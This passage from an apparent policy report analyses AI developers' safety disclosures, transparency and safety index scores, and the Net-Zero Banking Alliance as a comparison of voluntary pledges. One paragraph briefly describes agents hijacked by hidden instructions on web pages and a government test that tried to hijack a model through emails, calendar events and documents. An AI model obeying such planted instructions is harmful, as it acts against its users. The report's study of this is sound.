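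Even an independent tester may not know whether the public will get the model it tested. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that no outsider can confirm that the system a company tested is the one people are using. That was the main uncertainty about Deep Think. Tang compares AI models with operating systems, whose makers can give each component a hash value, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents change. If Google had published a hash value for each model it tested, and outsiders could have checked it against the running system, they could have told whether Deep Think was using Gemini 3 Pro.

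### From chat models to agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or writing and running code, with limited supervision. Most are language models with tools, memory and instructions built around them. A team led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge updated the AI Agent Index in February 2026. The index covers thirty prominent agents and what their developers had disclosed by the end of 2025.

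The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the thirty AI agents studied had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. They had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the thirteen agents that the study classes as having frontier levels of autonomy.

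Staufer argues that a report on the underlying model isn't enough, because important behaviour also comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. For instance, a web page with hidden instructions can hijack an agent that reads it, but not a model without web access. Reports on models often leave out tests for this kind of hijacking too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tried to hijack Z.ai's GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events and documents, and noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security.

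Reporting on agents looks like the start of a second adoption curve with the same pioneers. Developers have done it for four of thirty agents, or 13 percent, which is near the bottom of the range where Rogers places takeoff. Those four agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that published the first three safety frameworks. If reporting on agents were the next version of a settled practice, most developers would have adopted it at once, as Lin's subscribers did.

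But the index covers a different group of companies as well as a different practice. Outside China, almost all its agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so many of their developers had no frontier model of their own to report on and can't be said to have lapsed. The three pioneers have extended their existing practice to some of their agents, while everyone else would be adopting it for the first time.

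The missing information fits this explanation. Developers left 43 percent of the safety-related fields blank for chat agents, 63 percent for business agents and 64 percent for browser agents. They disclosed most about the products closest to the chat models on which the practice began. Browser agents also operate with the most autonomy, so developers disclose least about some of the agents that most need testing. These figures cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether disclosure is improving.

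### How far transparency fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists 100 kinds of information, from training data to risk tests and the uses of the model, and gives a developer one point for each kind it discloses. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions. In the latest, two researchers separately scored every company on all 100 items and agreed 89.4 percent of the time before settling their differences.

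| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

These averages suggest that transparency improved greatly and then fell most of the way back, but both changes are partly due to the method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This was a real gain in transparency, but it came in response to the researchers' request.

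Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and six of them have appeared in all three.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | not scored in 2023 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | not scored in 2023 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | +10 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | +1 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | +27 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | −13 |
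| Meta | 31 | −29 | −23 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | not scored in 2023 |

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the average comes from a change in which companies the index covers. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025. Without them the average would have been 49, so they account for about 8.5 points of the fall. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had scored above average, and their departure accounts for roughly another 3 points. The nine companies in both editions fell by between 5 and 6 points on average.

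Some of that remaining fall also reflects who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, but the researchers had to compile them in 2025. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as the others, partly because a company can supply information that outsiders can't find. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, the average score fell by less than two points. Five of the seven scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer kept the average from falling further.

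The indicators changed too. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones and only nine are unchanged. Many are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. Others are more lenient, such as those that now cover only a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. Measuring the effect of these changes would require scoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

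Wan and colleagues do give examples of companies that stopped disclosing information, which new criteria can't explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta gave the type of chip it used but not the number. So part of the decline is real, though that part is much smaller than 17 points.

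Few of these examples concern safety. Only five of the 100 indicators cover risks and their evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned three points on those five, and Google and Meta each earned one. OpenAI lost most of its points on data, computing and other details of how it builds its models, so we can infer little about its safety reports from its low total.

Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked at the top in 2023 and at the bottom in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon started at the bottom and gained the most. Some movement towards the middle is normal in any repeated ranking, because a company near the top has more room to fall. Even allowing for that, the pattern is the reverse of what the fourth prediction suggests.

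The sharpest drop was in participation. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30 percent in 2025. The number of participants fell from fourteen to seven, and all seven had taken part before. The increase in invitations from 19 to 23 explains only a little of the lower rate. Some companies that declined said this kind of transparency did not suit a business like theirs. One said its team was too busy, a problem that can recur whenever a report is due.

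## Nine developers on the AI Safety Index, sorted into adoption paths

We need a graded score for each company at several dates to sort AI developers into the eight adoption paths from the Negev study. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the closest available source. It has appeared four times since December 2024, and the latest edition kept all 35 indicators from the previous one and added only two.

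### How a company gets its grade

The index covers six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** how thoroughly a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders can test them too.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks and, since July 2026, safety incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how well the company's published policy identifies, measures and treats risks, and whom it makes responsible.
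- **Existential safety:** plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** what it discloses, which commitments it has joined and how it lobbies on safety laws.

The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. Outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. Each letter has a fixed description. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), for example, a C in risk assessment meant a serious effort "with notable limitations". But the experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

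The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain. The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. The overall letter is the highest one whose value the score reaches, so OpenAI's 2.28 in July 2026 earned a C because a C+ requires 2.3. (One passage of the July report calls it a C+.)

The institute says it cannot verify what companies report, and it leaves out the security of model weights because companies disclose too little about it. The overall score also mixes voluntary safety practices with benchmark results and lobbying, so it is only a rough measure of adoption.

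The first edition covered six companies. The institute added DeepSeek in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), Alibaba in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and Mistral in July 2026. The July 2026 edition was still the latest in early December.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
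| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **1.40** | **1.56** | **1.27** |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Experts | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Evidence up to | Nov 27, 2024 | June 24, 2025 | Nov 8, 2025 | June 3, 2026 |

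### Applying the rules

Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues classify each village by its latest intensity, entry time, adoption-over-time index and latest trajectory. The same four measures can be calculated from the companies' scores, with some difficulty.

**Latest intensity** comes from the July 2026 scores, which have a mean of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The middle tier extends 0.44 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 0.92 to 1.63. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are above this range, Meta is inside it, and the other five developers are below it.

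**Entry time** can't be applied. It is the date when an adopter first reaches 20 percent of the mean, and all nine companies were already past that level when the institute first graded them. Even DeepSeek's score of 0.37 in July 2025 was 26 percent of the mean. Applying the definition literally would make Mistral a late adopter because the institute added it late.

The publication date of a company's first safety framework could substitute for entry time. Compared with the average date for all twelve publishers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were early, and Meta and xAI were late. But if we average only the five publishers that the index covers, Google DeepMind moves to the middle and fits no path, because none combines middle entry with high scores. The labels below therefore ignore entry time.

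**The adoption over time index** compares the area under a company's curve with the area under the curve of the mean. The Negev study fitted smooth curves, but four scores are too few for that, so this report joins them with straight lines. The area under the line between two editions is the average of their scores multiplied by the number of days between their evidence dates. For Anthropic's first interval, that is (2.13 + 2.64)/2 × 209 = 498.5.

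| | First 209 days | Next 137 days | Last 207 days | Total | Share of the mean's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 498.5 | 363.7 | 551.7 | 1,413.9 | 183% |
| Meta | 178.7 | 148.0 | 250.5 | 577.1 | 75% |
| xAI | 206.9 | 164.4 | 188.4 | 559.7 | 72% |
| Mean of all companies | 276.8 | 202.3 | 293.0 | 772.1 | 100% |

The final step adjusts each developer's index for time spent on the other side of the mean. In every edition, Anthropic was above the mean and xAI was below it, so their indices stay at 183 and 72.

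Meta crossed the mean once, moving from 0.46 below it in December 2025 to 0.05 above it in July 2026. Linear interpolation puts the crossing 188 days into this last interval, so Meta was above the mean for 19 of the 553 days. The fraction $f$ is therefore 19/553, or 0.034. Meta's area is 25 points short of 100, so its reward is 0.034 × 25, or 0.9 points, and its index is 76.

For DeepSeek and Alibaba, which joined later, the calculation covers only the period since their first score. Mistral has only one score and therefore no curve. The other eight companies' indices average 99, and the middle tier runs from 79 to 119.

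The same curves determine the **latest trajectory**. Meta is "uphill", and the seven other companies with a curve are "stable" because they never crossed the mean.

| Company | Index | Latest trajectory | Latest intensity (mean = 100) | Adoption path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 183, high | stable | 209, high | leading |
| OpenAI | 147, high | stable | 179, high | leading |
| Google DeepMind | 134, high | stable | 158, high | leading |
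| Meta | 76, low | uphill | 104, medium | none fits |
| Z.ai | 66, low | stable | 69, low | lagging |
| Alibaba | 65, low | stable | 68, low | lagging |
| xAI | 72, low | stable | 51, low | lagging |
| DeepSeek | 50, low | stable | 37, low | lagging |
| Mistral | none | none | 26, low | too little data |

Meta falls into one of the gaps in the rules. Its current score is medium, which rules out the lagging path, but its index is too low for the moderate path.

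No company is on either of the two retreating paths, although xAI lost 44 percent of its score between the last two editions and DeepSeek lost 54 percent. Under the rules, a company retreats only when it falls below the mean, so one that was already below it can lose half its score and still count as stable. A leader can also lose much of its score without changing path. If the other scores stayed the same, Google DeepMind would move to a retreating path only if it fell below 1.18, a loss of about two-fifths of its score.

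The labels also did not predict which developers' scores would fall. The same calculation on the first three editions puts Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek on the lagging path in December 2025. By July, Meta's score had risen by 20 percent, while the other three scores had fallen by 21 to 54 percent.

### How stable the labels are

The six companies that appear in every edition averaged 1.63 in July 2026, well above Meta's 1.32, so Meta never crossed their mean. Meta's "uphill" trajectory depends entirely on Mistral's arrival. Without Mistral, the overall average in July 2026 would have been 1.39, but Mistral's low score pulled it down to 1.27, below Meta's score.

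The six companies otherwise keep their labels, and Meta still fits no path. Google DeepMind narrowly remains a leader, because its index is 118.6 and the high tier starts at 117.3. The sample formula for the standard deviation, which divides by five instead of six, would raise that boundary to 119.0 and leave Google DeepMind without a path too.

Setting the tier boundary at 0.44 standard deviations assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. The nine companies' scores fall into two clusters instead, so other boundaries are just as defensible. The next table shows the effect of moving the boundary, using the original scores and leaving out Mistral.

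| Standard deviations either side of the mean | Leading | Moderate | Lagging | No path fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | none | Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek | Meta |
| 0.44 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | none | Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek | Meta |
| 0.50 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | none | Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek | Meta, Z.ai |
| 0.75 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba | DeepSeek | xAI |
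| 1.00 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI | DeepSeek | none |

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek keep their labels at every width. Z.ai loses its label at a width of 0.50, while Alibaba, whose score is 0.01 lower, keeps its own. Z.ai is about 0.05 points short of the middle tier. If five experts graded a domain, one of them could close that gap by giving Z.ai a C− there instead of an F.

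**Using the safety framework grade.** The framework domain is closer to a single voluntary practice than the overall score is.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | D− | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D− | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C− |
| xAI | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | F | D− | D− |
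| Alibaba | | | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | | F | F | F |
| Mistral | | | | F |

The July 2026 grades, converted to numbers, average 1.23, and the middle tier runs from 0.82 to 1.64. The same three developers still lead, and Z.ai and Alibaba still lag. DeepSeek counts as non-adopting because it got an F every time it was graded, although it published a policy in December 2026, after the latest edition.

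Meta and xAI change the most. Meta's grade of C−, worth 1.7 points, puts it just inside the high tier. Because its framework came late and its trajectory is uphill, Meta is on the leaping path, the rarest of the eight paths in the Negev.

xAI rose above the mean in 2025 and fell below it in 2026, so its trajectory is finally downhill. Its grade is still medium, though, and the declining moderate path requires a low one, so no path fits.

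These crossings are uncertain because the institute published only letter grades for this domain after 2024, and each grade covers a range of scores. In December 2025, xAI's D+ converted to 1.30 and the mean was 1.28, so the exact scores might show no crossing.

The framework grade also covers more than published frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba hadn't published a framework, but each got a D−, partly because the experts gave them credit for having safety teams.

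Anthropic and OpenAI rank at the top in all three tests, and DeepSeek ranks at the bottom in the two that include it. Readers can see this from the scores without a typology. The labels for the developers in between depend on largely arbitrary choices.

### Whether falls cluster among low scorers

Between December 2025 and July 2026, letter grades fell at OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and rose at Meta. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points but crossed a grade boundary, while Alibaba lost 0.11 points but kept its D−. Point scores fell at seven of the eight companies and rose only at Meta.

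The large falls were all among low scorers. The top three developers lost an average of 0.04 points, and the other five lost an average of 0.24 even with Meta's gain included. There are two problems with treating this as support for the prediction that abandonment is concentrated among late adopters.

The low scorers' grades swing in both directions. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in one edition and lost 0.55 in the next, and Z.ai gained 0.50 and then lost 0.24. Over the last two intervals, the scores of Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek moved by an average of 0.35 points per edition, about three times as much as those of the top three. Experts have less evidence about these companies, so a few new documents or a different reading of old ones can change a grade a lot.

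The other problem is that low scorers are often non-adopters. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework, so they could not abandon one. Of the two developers in the index that published frameworks late, xAI fell and Meta rose.

The gap between the leaders' scores and the rest has widened. Among the six companies in every edition, the top three led the bottom three by 0.83 points in December 2024, 1.20 in July 2025, 1.22 in December 2025 and 1.37 in July 2026. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) described "a clear and growing divide" between the two groups. The gap had hardly grown since that July, but it grew more by July 2026. If the leaders' practices were spreading to the other companies, the gap should eventually shrink.

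### Changed conduct or changed grading

New indicators explain little of the latest decline. The institute added two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. The table shows the average change in each domain for the eight companies graded in both editions, with letter grades converted to numbers.

| Domain | Indicators, December 2025 | Indicators, July 2026 | Average change |
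|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | −0.59 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4 | −0.41 |
| Information sharing | 10 | 10 | −0.30 |
| Current harms | 7 | 9 | +0.08 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 | +0.08 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4 | +0.11 |

Only the current harms domain had new indicators, and it improved slightly. The three domains that fell kept the same indicators. The individual figures are approximate because of rounding, but together they imply an overall fall of 0.17 points, close to the 0.16 in the published scores. Earlier comparisons are less reliable because the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 after the first edition.

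The panel also changed, as two of its eight experts left after December 2025 and one joined. If five experts grade a domain, and one who would have given a company a C is replaced by one who gives it an F, the company's domain score falls by 0.4. Its overall score falls by 0.07, as much as Google DeepMind's did. If this happened in all six domains, the overall score would fall by 0.4, still less than xAI's or DeepSeek's did. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the six experts who stayed became stricter.

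Rising standards are a more likely explanation for part of the decline. Six of the eight companies received a lower grade for risk assessment, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from B to C+. It is unlikely that all six started testing less carefully within seven months. The experts may instead have expected more from companies whose models had become more dangerous. For July 2026, the institute also gave the experts a summary of what the EU's Code and new American state laws require, although it told them not to use it as a marking scheme.

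Some evidence suggests that conduct changed in this domain as well. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only trials that measured whether a model helps human participants with dangerous biology. A year later, it found that no company had run such a trial on the model the institute examined.

The clearest changes in conduct are at Meta and xAI. Meta ran more evaluations, published a fuller framework and returned the institute's survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey. Its grade fell from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance. These two domains account for about three-quarters of the fall in its overall score. The survey is one of the indicators for information sharing and supplies much of the evidence on whistleblowing, so xAI may have lost some of those points for disclosing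 less about its practices rather than for dropping any.

DeepSeek's and Z.ai's falls are harder to attribute to their conduct. Both fell to F in risk assessment and governance, but the institute says it based the weaker companies' governance grades largely on an absence of evidence. It does not say that either company withdrew a practice.

The scores barely reflected one known withdrawal. Between the two editions, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, and the experts criticised it for doing so. Its overall score fell by only 0.01, and its safety framework grade rose from C+ to B− because the experts still judged its framework the most detailed. A company can therefore break the promise that critics care about most and still improve its grade in the same domain if it adds enough elsewhere.

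## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: a voluntary pledge from launch to closure

AI developers are still adopting and revising their safety practices, so their records can't show how a voluntary pledge ends. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks that promised to reduce the greenhouse gas emissions they finance, lasted from April 2021 to October 2025. Its membership rose steadily for three and a half years, and then banks left and it closed within ten months.

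### The promise and its deadlines

The UN Environment Programme launched the alliance on April 21, 2021, with 43 founding banks. According to UNEP's *Mark Carney, UN Race to Zero campaign, COP26 Presidency launch Net Zero* (2021), each bank promised to align its lending and investments with a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. The main deadlines depended on when a bank joined:

- **Within 18 months**, it had to set its first targets for 2030, starting with the sectors where it could have most effect.
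- **Within a year of setting them**, it had to start reporting progress against a plan for meeting them.
- **Within 36 months**, it had to set targets for all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, including coal, cement, and oil and gas.

A bank could lose its membership for failing to report its progress, but *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) calls it unclear whether a bank faced any sanction for breaking the commitments themselves.

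The *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024), published by UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance, found that 97 percent of the banks due to set targets by the end of May 2024 had done so. Of the banks due to publish a plan, 65 percent had.

### What a forecaster would have seen in mid-2024

In November 2024, UNEP FI listed all 146 members and the month each had signed. Counting the signatures by date shows how the alliance grew. The early counts are about three too low because the list omits banks that were no longer members.

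Nearly a third of the 97 banks that joined in 2021 and stayed on the list signed in October, just before the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. As with safety frameworks before the Paris summit, an event seems to have set the date. Growth was fastest at the beginning, so a logistic curve fits poorly. The Bass equation without imitation does better:

$$N(t) = K - Ae^{-rt}$$

Here $N$ is the number of members, $K$ is the ceiling, $A$ is the initial distance from the ceiling, $r$ is the rate at which that distance closes, and $t$ is the number of half-years since June 2021. The best fit to the seven half-yearly counts up to June 2024 has values of about $K = 145$, $A = 93.5$ and $r = 0.53$.

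| Date | Members | Curve fitted to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 49 | 51 |
| December 2021 | 97 | 90 |
| June 2022 | 110 | 113 |
| December 2022 | 123 | 126 |
| June 2023 | 129 | 134 |
| December 2023 | 141 | 138 |
| June 2024 | 144 | 141 |
| November 2024 | 146 | 142 |
| April 2025 | more than 120 | 143 |
| October 2025 | alliance closed | 144 |

A forecaster using this curve would have predicted that membership would level off at about 145 banks. Growth slowed gradually, as the theory requires, and the forecast was nearly right until November 2024.

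Adding drop-out to the equation would not have helped, because the drop-out rate until then gave no sign that it was about to jump. Only three of the 43 founders had left (GLS, Coopeservidores, and Credit Suisse after UBS took it over), or about 2 percent a year.

The warnings appeared in news reports rather than in the membership data. Sastry and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report from September 2022 that American banks were threatening to leave the alliance over legal risks. In 2023 half the members of a sister alliance for insurers quit, and Munich Re cited "material antitrust risks", according to NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance, Critics Say Too Soon to Declare*. A forecaster who knew this might have predicted trouble but would have had to guess the timing.

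### Who left first

Goldman Sachs left the alliance on December 6, 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) gives the order of the American exits, and Morningstar DBRS's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) gives the dates of the later waves. The table combines these exit dates with the signing dates of twenty large or prominent banks that left.

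| Left | Banks | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo | October 2021 |
| December 2024 | Citigroup, Bank of America | April 2021 (founders) |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley | April 2021 (founder) |
| January 2025 | JPMorgan | October 2021 |
| January–February 2025 | Canada's six largest banks | October 2021 |
| Early 2025 | Macquarie (Australia) | October 2021 |
| March 2025 | MUFG (Japan) | June 2021 |
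| March 2025 | Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui (Japan) | October 2021 |
| April 2025 | Triodos (Netherlands) | April 2021 (founder) |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays, UBS | April 2021 (founders) |

The first two banks to leave had joined six months after the launch, so neither the founders nor the latest members left first. The twenty leavers include 7 of the 40 founders still on the November 2024 list (18 percent), 13 of the 57 banks that joined later in 2021 (23 percent), and none of the 49 that joined from 2022 onwards. The true figure for late joiners is probably above zero, because the press paid less attention to smaller banks.

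Country and size predict the early exits much better than joining dates do. Three of the four American founders left, and so did three of the five American banks that joined later. The three that don't appear among the leavers (Amalgamated, Areti and Climate First) are all small. ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?* calculates that the exits in December and January cut the number of member banks by only about 8 percent but their total assets by 22 percent.

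Among the farmers Rogers studied, late adopters with little money dropped out most. The banks that left the alliance, by contrast, included some of the richest in the world. Two of them, Morgan Stanley and HSBC, had helped run it as members of its steering group until July 2024.

### Looser rules, then closure

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to weaken the commitment. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* compares the old and new guidelines. The old ones required banks to set targets ("shall"), while the new ones only recommended it. The aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C became "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5 degrees". Banks also no longer had to explain any departure from the guidelines, according to ABN AMRO's *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*.

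The alliance's chair said that 90 percent of members supported the changes, and he hoped they would attract more banks. Triodos left the same day because it thought the new rules were too weak. BankTrack's *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance* reports that a year earlier, Triodos had joined Amalgamated and Ecology Building Society in warning that the previous guidelines already gave banks too much leeway. Therefore, although Triodos abandoned the alliance, its exit hardly counts as abandoning the practice.

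HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer despite the looser rules. On August 27 the alliance paused its activities and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. Members agreed, and the alliance stopped operating on October 3, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The guidance remains available to any bank.

### Politics, deadlines and competitors

All six American banks that left did so after Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024, as Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025) notes. Republican politicians had suggested that membership could breach antitrust (competition) law. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It’s Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024) also mentions investigations and lawsuits.

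The banks said little about politics, and Wells Fargo and JPMorgan gave no reason for leaving. A person familiar with Goldman Sachs's decision told Bloomberg that the main motive was the need to comply with mandatory reporting rules, especially the European Union's (*Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks*, 2024). A bank might well lose interest in a voluntary scheme once it has to file similar reports by law, but European banks faced the same EU rules, and most of the large ones stayed longer.

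Climate campaigner Allison Fajans-Turner told Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) that banks were becoming reluctant because the alliance's deadlines for detailed plans were arriving. The dates partly support this. Banks that joined in October 2021 owed their full set of sector targets in October 2024, two months before Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo left. In March 2024, members also voted to include the emissions from helping clients issue shares and bonds, which UNEP FI (2024) described as some banks' largest source of emissions. Members with a lot of this business had until November 2025 to update their targets.

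However, difficulty in meeting the targets doesn't explain who left. The founders' deadline for a full set of targets was April 2024. HSBC, Barclays and UBS stayed for more than a year after that and left when the targets were no longer compulsory. Almost all the banks that had missed the deadline were from emerging markets, while the leavers in the table came from rich countries.

Commercial incentives had also changed. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* argues that business mattered more than politics, because the war in Ukraine had made oil and gas more profitable. When European banks cut their lending to fossil fuel companies, other lenders took the business. This helps explain why banks wanted to leave the pledge, but energy prices rose well before the exits, so the American election better explains the timing.

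Competitors' exits may have mattered too. Six American banks left within about a month, as a threshold model would predict, but the same would have happened if each bank had reacted separately to the election. Share prices offer a little more evidence. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that, on average, leaving had no significant effect on a bank's own share price, but on several exit dates the shares of banks that remained in the alliance fell. Investors seem to have thought that staying became more costly as others left, which would have given the remaining members a reason to follow.

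### Whether membership changed lending

Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's register of loans, which covers nearly all lending to companies within the euro area. They compared members' lending to the sectors that members had targeted with non-members' lending to the same sectors, before and after the members joined. They also accounted for changes in how much companies wanted to borrow.

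They found no evidence that members had cut their lending to those sectors, and their estimates rule out a reduction of more than 2.6 percent. Members did not charge polluting companies higher interest rates or expand their financing of renewable power more than other banks did. The members' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions, so there was also no sign that members kept lending but pressed their customers to become cleaner.

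Joining improved a bank's rating on environmental and social performance, but its lending did not change. This is strong evidence of symbolic adoption. Nearly every member was setting its targets on time during this period, so the alliance would have scored highly on a checklist of published targets.

*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 large banking groups from 2015 to 2022. It looked mainly at three other climate initiatives and used net-zero pledges as a further check. All the banks shifted their lending away from high-emission sectors, but signatories did so no more than the others. Looking only at signatories would have made the pledges seem responsible for the shift. The scores for the White House AI commitments have the same weakness because they cover only companies that signed.

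Hale and colleagues cite a more favourable study by Kacperczyk and Peydró, which found that banks with climate commitments moved money from high-emission to low-emission companies, although the high-emission companies did not become cleaner as a result. The alliance members' targets were for 2030, so banks may have planned to change their lending later.

Investors at first expected the pledge to be expensive. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that the founders' share prices fell by about 2 percent when they joined, while later signings had no significant effect. This fits the idea that early adopters take on more than late ones, but share prices reflect what investors expected, not what the banks did.

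Neither lending study covers the period after the exits. Goldman Sachs said when it quit that it had the capabilities to achieve its goals, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs quits global climate coalition for banks* (2024). If membership did not change banks' lending, leaving may not have changed it much either. The loan register can't show whether the big leavers' lending changed, because it covers only banks headquartered in the euro area, and Triodos is the only one of the twenty that qualifies.

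### Differences between banks and AI developers

The alliance is a useful case partly because it failed, so it can show that a collapse may follow a smooth adoption curve, but not how often this happens. The insurers' alliance and a similar one for asset managers also struggled, but they faced much the same political pressure, so they are not independent cases.

With 146 members, the alliance also provides enough data to fit a curve and compare rates of departure, which the twenty Seoul signatories and twelve safety frameworks do not. The politics differ too. American officials attacked the banks for cooperating on climate, whereas the White House invited AI companies to sign a joint accord on safety. A change in the government's attitude could still affect AI developers in the same way as the banks, and the developers have similar worries about competition law.

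Banks and AI developers differ most in how they retreat from their commitments. A bank could resign from the alliance on a particular day, and newspapers would report it. AI developers have mostly stayed signatories and rewritten their own policies, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The alliance's closest equivalent is its April 2025 vote, which weakened the commitments of more than 120 banks at once. Triodos was the only bank in the table to leave that month.
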